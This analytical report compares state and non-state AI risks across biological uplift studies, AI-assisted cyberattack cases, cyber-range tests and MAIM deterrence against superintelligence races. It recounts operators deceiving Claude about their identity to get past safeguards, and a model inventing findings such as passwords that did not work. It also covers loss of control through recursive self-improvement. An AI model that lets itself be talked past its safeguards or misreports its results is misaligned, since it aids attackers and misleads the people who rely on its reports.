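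History provides a partial check. Ten attempts a year would add up to 250 over 25 years. The chance that none would succeed is about 78 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, but only about 0.1 per cent at a rate of 2.7 per cent. So if there really had been ten serious attempts a year, the past success rate must have been well below the one that Snyder-Beattie's ratio needs. This is compatible with his view, because he expects technology to raise the rate. But ten attempts a year may be far too high an estimate, since Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. At one attempt a year and a success rate of 2.7 per cent, the chance of no success in 25 years would be roughly even.

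AI companies may eventually be able to supply better data on attempts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the broadcaster WDBO, unnamed actors asked the company's models for help with research that could have led to biological weapons. However, a suspicious request to a chatbot falls far short of an attempted attack, and a count of such requests would need to distinguish among terrorists, state employees and reckless researchers.

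AI could also change how many people are able to try. Suppose that one skilled person in a million attempts an attack each year. With 250,000 skilled people in the world, there would be one attempt every four years. If AI gave 50 million people the same skill, there would be 50 attempts a year, even if nobody had become more malicious. The good behaviour of today's biologists is therefore only limited reassurance. Easier access to expertise could also increase the number of state programs, and each new one would add to the risk of an accident.

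The formula counts events, but some events kill far more people than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state accident kills 1,000 people on average, because the government knows what escaped and responds at once, while a successful terrorist attack kills 100,000. State programs then cause 50 expected deaths a year and terrorists 1,000, although state releases are five times as frequent. If the programs held far deadlier weapons than any terrorist could make, states would again be the greater threat. The count also depends on how severe an event must be to be included. Snyder-Beattie considers only civilisation-scale disasters, so his total would exclude the anthrax letters.

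Snyder-Beattie concedes that a government that released a catastrophic pathogen on purpose would probably do so in a war that also involved nuclear weapons. The pathogen would then spread when hospitals, vaccine factories and international cooperation were least able to cope. An analyst who adds up separate yearly risks will miss this overlap. It is some reason to put great-power relations first, even if deliberate release is very unlikely in an ordinary year.

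### What novices gained from AI

AI might change the success rate of unskilled attackers most, and researchers have begun to measure something related to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off.

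The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made participants worse, and because so few people in either group succeeded, it is also poor evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

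Less demanding measures favoured the AI group. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them kept a cell culture growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Combining results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The estimate should be treated with some caution because they did this analysis after seeing that the main result was uninformative.

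In the invented example above, non-state groups overtook states when their success rate rose fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. A 1.4-fold improvement would raise it only to 0.14 per cent, and even the top of the interval would raise it only to 0.26 per cent. An attack involves many tasks, but the trial gives no sign that the gains multiply across them. If they did, making each of five tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed would make the whole sequence almost six times as likely to succeed. For the three core tasks together, the estimated improvement was 1.32-fold, perhaps because the same few capable people tended to succeed at several tasks with or without help.

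A second study from the same period found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds outside science and engineering answered many written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task, either with AI or with only the internet. Overall, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

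The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison somewhat favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, because people discarded or failed to ask for some of the best help available. A system that needed less direction could therefore help novices more than these models did. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

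The two findings are compatible because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing the work. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, apparently because watching someone handle equipment taught them things that text did not.

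Neither study measures the chance that a terrorist would succeed. Participants in the laboratory trial had free materials and equipment and no reason to hide, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker may have years. They also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the newest AI could enable. Both studies excluded trained biologists, so they provide very little evidence about a skilled terrorist team and none about a state program.

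### Skilled teams and state programs

Anthropic's tests are more relevant to these actors. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is essentially the novice threshold of its 2025 policy, narrowed to chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. Such a team could belong to a state program or an unusually rich terrorist organisation.

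In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, though it found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had them. The decision therefore doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

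Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and two of the three teams without such an expert outscored every team that had one. Independent graders estimated that plans of this quality would otherwise have taken between 40 and 95 working days.

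When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with the next model, the specialists did slightly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. With six teams in one exercise and five in the other, one gifted participant could change the ranking. Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, points out how much the decision depends on such labour-intensive human tests.

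These exercises produced only written plans. In a separate test of Mythos 5, five teams, each including a biologist, worked on catastrophic attack scenarios, and evaluators found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also found that users with the expertise to challenge the newer Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A trained team therefore gains more from the same model than a novice does, and is more likely to complete the laboratory work afterwards.

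How close these models are to a dangerous level depends partly on how Anthropic defines that level. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, a model met an earlier version of the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced expert teams cause far more damage than COVID-19. The current version drops the comparison with COVID-19 but requires that the model be able to replace rare experts. Mythos 5 probably makes capable experts faster and more likely to succeed, which would count as significant help but not as replacement. For a reader worried mainly about states, that finding matters more than the fact that the model did not reach the threshold, because a state program usually has experts already.

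Signs of the same problem appeared earlier. James Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy of attackers, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. This is weaker than a finding that the model would help them. But Anthropic also expected that it might soon be difficult or impossible to give clear assurances about the next threshold, so better models could leave the state risk more uncertain even after extensive testing.

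A state may also be able to get around the safeguards. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without its filters, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are currently making this a priority. If one did, its scientists would also have laboratories where they could find the model's errors.

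Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports their view. That doesn't make states the greater danger, because sophisticated actors can also be non-state attackers. The magazine's example is a disgruntled virologist, who might already work in a suitable laboratory. So far, AI appears to do more to extend what skilled people can do, whether or not they work for a state, than to make unskilled people skilled. Snyder-Beattie's 80 per cent forecast allows for skilled terrorists, but it requires non-state attackers to become much more successful than they have been. The forecast would be considerably more convincing if a laboratory trial found that novices with a current model finished several times as often as those without one.

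## Who has used AI in cyberattacks, and what does the record show?

Both governments and criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, so researchers can study real cases, whereas they have to judge AI's effect on biological attacks from laboratory trials and written plans. Most of the public evidence on these cyberattacks comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies on such companies' security analyses for its statement that state-associated groups and other malicious actors use AI in their operations. The cases below are attacks that people ordered, although AISI has also seen AI agents act without orders during a test.

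### The first cases, in 2025

In July 2025 someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes Anthropic saying some were higher. Anthropic classed the operation as cybercrime, and the ransom demands support that classification.

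Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person had done work that might once have taken a team. OODA Loop quoted him as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic said that humans were still very much in the loop in the same operation. Both descriptions can be true if a person directed the attack while the model carried out the steps, but they show how loosely people use the word "autonomous".

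Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers cases from the same month that involved states. North Korean IT workers used AI to hold fraudulent remote jobs, and a Chinese actor used Claude at nearly every stage of an attack.

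The best-known state case followed in September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and deceived Anthropic's model, Claude, about their own identity. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing what Claude had done in one to four hours.

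The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign while it banned accounts and warned the victims.

The attribution to a state is less firm than the case's fame suggests. Anthropic did not explain in its 2025 account how it identified the sponsor, and in its next major threat report it called the campaign only "suspected" state-sponsored. The company probably has evidence it doesn't want to reveal, but outsiders cannot check it.

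### Cases from 2026

The table gives the main cyber cases in that next report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Actor | How firm the attribution is | What AI did | Scale and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operators (GTG-20006) | Fairly firm: methods and targets fit a Russian state group, and public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard agrees | Built and repaired tools, ran deceptive email campaigns, organised stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; mail stolen from at least eight, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
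| Chinese-speaking operators (GTG-10007) | Mixed: Anthropic identified two as students but names no government sponsor | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, collected public military documents | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen data stolen; over a dozen possible new flaws found in one month |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal data-theft group (GTG-50014) | Suspected | Nearly all the work in one break-in | Data on about 200 customers of one software company; over a terabyte from another firm |
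| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Language and motive only | Attacked many targets in parallel | 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | One person, known by language and political targets | Helped write new attack code, managed other AI agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; data on political donors and party members stolen |

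The Chinese-speaking group is hard to classify as a state or non-state actor. One member had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group gathered material that matched state intelligence priorities, which suggests it worked for a government. But its hands-on break-ins mostly targeted victims inside China. The members could have been contractors, or students building a portfolio for future employers.

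The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and none worked. The same person did steal other customers' access keys, the codes that let software use a hosted model, and the hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys make it harder for a provider to ban attackers, because the attackers appear to be legitimate customers, but filters on what the model will do still apply to a stolen account.

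Anthropic's cases support the claim that a few small groups have run campaigns on a scale that used to need a team. They don't establish Anthropic's broader conclusion that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state and criminal attackers, or the stronger claim in CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical, so comparing them with state attackers means comparing unusually capable criminals with states. The success rates are also hard to compare. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets and GTG-1002 into only a handful of about 30, but political parties and their suppliers are probably easier to break into than major technology companies.

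Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary misuse, because the sample is larger. It found that high-risk actors stood out less for their technical skill than for how well they got AI systems to carry an attack through its successive stages. About 67 per cent of the accounts used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

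### What AI changes for each kind of attacker

A skilled state team mainly gains time from AI. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, a team limited only by its members' hours could take on five to ten times as many targets. The real gain is probably smaller because the team has to check the model's output.

The Russian operators also used AI to keep their tools working. Defenders normally slow an espionage group down when they learn to recognise its software, because the group's programmers must then replace it. The operators had AI agents watch for detection and make the changes. Anthropic thinks this could, at least in theory, let a capable group adapt faster than defenders can respond.

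AI saves criminals time too, but it also lets them do work they lacked the skills for. The ransomware seller could not have written the product unaided. Members of the suspected ShinyHunters network often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An unusual system used to give its owner some protection because few attackers would bother to learn it, but AI removes much of the effort of learning it.

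Cheaper attacks also make poorer victims worth attacking. Anthropic describes attackers' costs as falling while what a successful attack pays changes little. We should therefore expect more attacks on small organisations, which have few security staff. However, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's 2026 report, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

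### Has any attack come close to catastrophe?

Nobody has linked any of these attacks to mass deaths or to a long failure of power, water or banking. The victims did lose money, secrets and privacy, and some of the losses were large. At one airline, criminals reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The hacktivist published a searchable database of people affiliated with a political movement, which could expose them to threats.

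The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in electric-vehicle chargers in people's homes, which was the nearest thing to physical danger. As extortionists, they had a reason to exaggerate. In the 2025 extortion case, the thief threatened to publish data instead of locking victims' files. Locking a hospital's files would have endangered patients more immediately.

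Motive explains part of this. An extortionist wants a victim who can pay and a spy usually wants to stay hidden, so neither gains from causing a blackout. The non-state actors on record mostly wanted money or political attention. None of the main cyber cases involves a terrorist group seeking mass casualties, so we can learn little from them about what such a group could do with the same tools.

The cases suggest two ways a future attack could do more harm. One attacker who broke into a software company, a shared supplier, took data from thousands of its customers, and a group that wanted to disable systems might reach as many. Among state attackers, evidence suggests that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams for longer use. A government already inside a foreign network can decide later to do damage, perhaps during a war, so its restraint in peacetime does not show that it lacks the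 ability.

### What the record leaves out

Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. If an attacker uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. No provider sees attacks that use downloaded models, which are only months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

States probably leave fewer traces than criminals. An intelligence service can build its own models or run open ones in secret, and the groups that Anthropic caught had chosen to work through an American company that monitors its users. The number of cases on each side therefore says little about who attacks more often. A simple formula shows why:

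*known cases = attacks × share that use a monitored model × chance that the company notices and reports them*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that states and criminals each carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks. If 20 of the state attacks use a monitored model and the company reports a tenth of those, the public learns of two. If 80 of the criminal attacks use one and the company reports half, the public learns of 40. Criminals would then seem 20 times as active as states, although both carried out the same number of attacks.

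Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a foreign spy ring attracts more attention than a petty fraud, so the published record could overrepresent states. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which distortion is larger.

Uplift is hard to measure even in a well-documented case. Anthropic looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth, but nobody can observe the same attack without AI. ShinyHunters carried out large thefts before these AI tools were available, so some of its victims might have lost their data anyway.

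Governments could fill some of the gaps, but so far they have told the public little about the attackers. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not identify who was responsible.

The record also lags behind the technology. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, in the period to August 2026. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but the result also means that the known cases involve weaker models. Evidence of what the strongest models could do for an attacker therefore has to come from tests.

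### What leading models can do in tests

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack that AISI also used to test Kimi K3, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second range, built around industrial systems, in three of ten.

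If an attack succeeds three times in ten, a criminal who will accept any victim can try ten similar networks and have about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A spy who needs one ministry's files has only a 30 per cent chance on the first attempt, and a failure may alert the defenders. Attacks therefore become reliable enough for opportunistic crime well before they are reliable enough for targeted espionage.

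AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly six-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

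The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue long-term trends rather than represent a sudden jump. It cites a test of general programming, on which a forecast from early 2025 proved largely right. AISI's measurements carry more weight here because they concern cyberattacks, but AISI was unsure whether it had found a faster trend or two exceptional models. Only six of its tasks took a human eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them.

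For its next, much harder test, AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated research company with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run.

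At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts, so cost would not stop even a lone actor. But AISI switched off the safeguards for its test, which an ordinary customer cannot do. That obstacle would disappear if someone published an open-weight model with the same ability. AISI cautions that its past measurements don't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

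These ranges differ from real networks in important ways. Nobody was defending "The Last Ones", and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. "Zero Energy" had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off one Windows defence for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In a real attack, defenders may notice the intruder, cut off the affected machines and call the police.

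Other differences suggest the tests may be harder than real attacks. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guide could improve it. Many real networks contain old systems that nobody maintains. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the test network may be more secure than many live ones. But he also warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

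The cyber-range tests show that skilled labour is becoming a smaller obstacle for anyone with an unrestricted model. They can't measure how often real attacks will happen, because that depends on who wants to attack, what model access they have and what they do once inside.

### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Officials said they worried most about non-state actors. In May, AsiaOne reported government fears that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software, and the United States also raised the subject in talks with China.

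Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, recount how the Trump administration then changed course several times. In early June it set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

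The ban followed the discovery of a weakness that Anthropic said many openly available models shared. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have used one of those models instead. The ban also denied Mythos to defenders. A government worried about terrorists would have had more reason to restrict who could use Mythos than to ban it for everyone.

Restricted access had already done some good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. This was a small example of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders might have needed only a few weeks' head start. They expect biological threats to be harder to defend against because vaccines and protective stockpiles take much longer to prepare.

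There are no known attacks with Mythos, so building the model did not make the feared wave of terrorist and criminal attacks inevitable. This doesn't prove that the alarm was mistaken, since restricted access, quick repairs and Anthropic's safeguards may have prevented attacks, or few people may have been trying.

A head start of a few weeks may be enough for a company to fix its software, but its customers still have to install the fix. Ament and colleagues have shown that AI can turn a published security fix into a working attack, so releasing one can put slow customers at greater risk. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with known weaknesses within hours. A hospital that takes months to update its computers would still be exposed after the head start ended.

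## Can states deter one another from racing to superintelligence?

The attackers in the known cyber cases used existing models, but the main argument for building policy around states concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built. Superintelligence could let one government dominate its rivals, or it could escape human control. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities, comes closer.

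### Why superintelligence puts states first

Both dangers would come first from a frontier system. Small groups can't train one, and suppliers can't reliably keep a major power from getting one. If the dangers are real, a policy designed only to stop terrorists would do little to reduce them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect a state with superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and think it might even make other countries' nuclear weapons useless. Its lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. People would supervise little of this work, so a recursion is also a plausible way to lose control of the AI systems.

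Critics dispute most of the military argument. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive AI improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to a decisive advantage. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack on its missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. An essay in Lawfare adds that new weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, and that software is easier to copy than earlier weapons. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon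 to put AI to wide use, with no single finishing line.

In the RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. As a result, no single moment would let one country dominate. Mazarr is more worried about a growing number of separate incidents, such as an attack on infrastructure or an AI system that causes harm on its own. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks might come from other great powers. If he is right, that is a reason to move effort back towards non-state actors.

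It is also unclear whether superintelligence is near. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, cites forecasts of superintelligence as early as 2027. Mazarr expects a longer transition. Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on which forecast is right, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to threaten anyone over it. Mazarr sees neither government acting as though a decisive moment were close, and Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence.

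Loss of control is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a country's surviving nuclear warheads would not protect it from an AI system that nobody controls. Only states would pose this danger at first, but once somebody had built a superintelligent system, the cost of building another would presumably fall, as it has for other AI capabilities.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that no major power would wait quietly while a rival finished such a system. Under MAIM, a worried state would go through roughly these steps:

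1. It watches the rival's chips, data centres and leading scientists, mainly by spying.
2. It decides whether what it sees is intolerable. The clearest example is a recursion, with thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. A data centre that merely runs chatbots for consumers should not count.
3. It secretly sabotages the project, for instance by degrading a training run.
4. If the rival continues, it moves on to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres.
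5. As a last resort, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The gradual increase gives the rival several chances to back down. It also lets the saboteur find out whether a mild attack is enough.

MAIM relies on sabotage before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur can stay anonymous, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even without knowing who would do it.

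Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that states already have a motive for such sabotage and might act on it in a panic. To make this less likely, they propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, keep talking about what each could tolerate, and build data centres far from cities. Governments should also let rivals verify what goes on inside the data centres, they argue, perhaps with AI tools that inspect the code and report only whether the developer is complying.

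Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. They reason that a state that can still stop a rival's project next month has less reason to attack today.

### When the threat is strong enough

Let *q* be the chance that rivals detect and disable a project in time, *L* the racing state's loss if they do, and *G* its gain if they don't. The threat deters a race when

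*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*

which is the same as saying that *q* must exceed *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 100 and *L* is 40. Then *q* has to exceed about 71 per cent. Suppose also that rivals have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 90 per cent chance of disabling each data centre they attack. For a project at one site, *q* = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the developer spreads the project over several sites that can each finish the work alone, rivals have to disable them all.

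| Project | *q* | *qL* | (1 − *q*)*G* | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.81 | 32.4 | 19.0 | Yes |
| Two sites | 0.73 | 29.2 | 27.1 | Barely |
| Three sites | 0.66 | 26.2 | 34.4 | No |
| One hidden site, which rivals notice half the time | 0.45 | 18.0 | 55.0 | No |

The example overstates the benefit of dispersal if a large project needs all its sites at once. Hiding the project lowers *q* even then.

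The gain is the hardest quantity to estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM's proponents describe the stakes as total, with permanent dominance for the winner and subjugation or destruction for the loser. If *G* were 1,000, *q* would have to exceed 96 per cent.

A leader who feared losing control would expect a smaller gain from finishing the project. If finishing carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control, and losing control means a loss of 300, the expected gain falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, and *q* has to exceed only 33 per cent. Convincing a rival that superintelligence is hard to control could therefore help deterrence as much as better sabotage would.

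The condition also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. A study that RAND describes in a newsletter finds that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country hurries because it fears that the other will gain a decisive edge. If *C* is the expected loss from holding back, the threat deters only if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*G* + *C*. In the one-site example, a *C* of 15 is enough to make racing the better choice, because *qL* is 32.4 and the right-hand side is 34.

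Mutual threats can reduce *C*, because a state has less to fear from waiting if it expects its rival to be stopped too. The forum essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In this simple model, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, but only if *q* is high for both projects and both governments know it.

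### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. Russia may have even more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI. Each claim in the table assumes the ones above it are true.

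| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% | Chinese spies would probably notice an American breakaway that took months or years | China might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China could not rely on American promises about the use of overwhelming power | Attacks on American soil could start a war |
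| The United States backs down | About 60% | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It might think China was bluffing, or continue in underground data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would be wars, while in others American developers would continue at better-protected sites.

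The 25 per cent figure is rough, partly because the claims affect one another. If China expects fierce retaliation, it is less likely to attack. If American leaders expect China to attack and expect to back down themselves, they may decide not to race openly.

Delaney thinks that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks the control problem is almost hopeless without a long pause might accept considerable military risk to get one.

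### What a rival can see

AI Frontiers doubts that either government could follow the other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. American spies might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in a RAND exercise wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president would largely have to guess whether to order sabotage.

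Spying creates further problems. An agent who monitors a rival's progress may be able to steal its results, so the rival can't tell whether the spying is a precaution or an attempt to win the race. A leading state might also spread false information to make its program look less advanced.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state gains less from restraint if rivals may attack it anyway. If *f* is the chance of an attack on a state that holds back, the original condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*G*. With one site and an *f* of 0.3, the left side is 20.4 and the right side is 19, so the threat still narrowly deters racing. With an *f* of 0.4, the left side falls to 16.4 and racing becomes the better choice.

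Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not one that MAIM creates. They argue that their transparency measures would make mistakes less likely. They are right that intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel obliged to act on evidence it would otherwise have wanted to check.

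MIRI also finds the argument for transparency circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet it may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening other assets, but that would amount to blackmail, which the rival has reason to resist.

### Where to draw the line

Even a government with good intelligence on its rivals has to decide how much AI progress is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at recursive self-improvement, but MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Making a model better at ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and developers can keep improving it after training. A country could therefore approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney adds that it could also increase its number of chips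 in similarly small steps.

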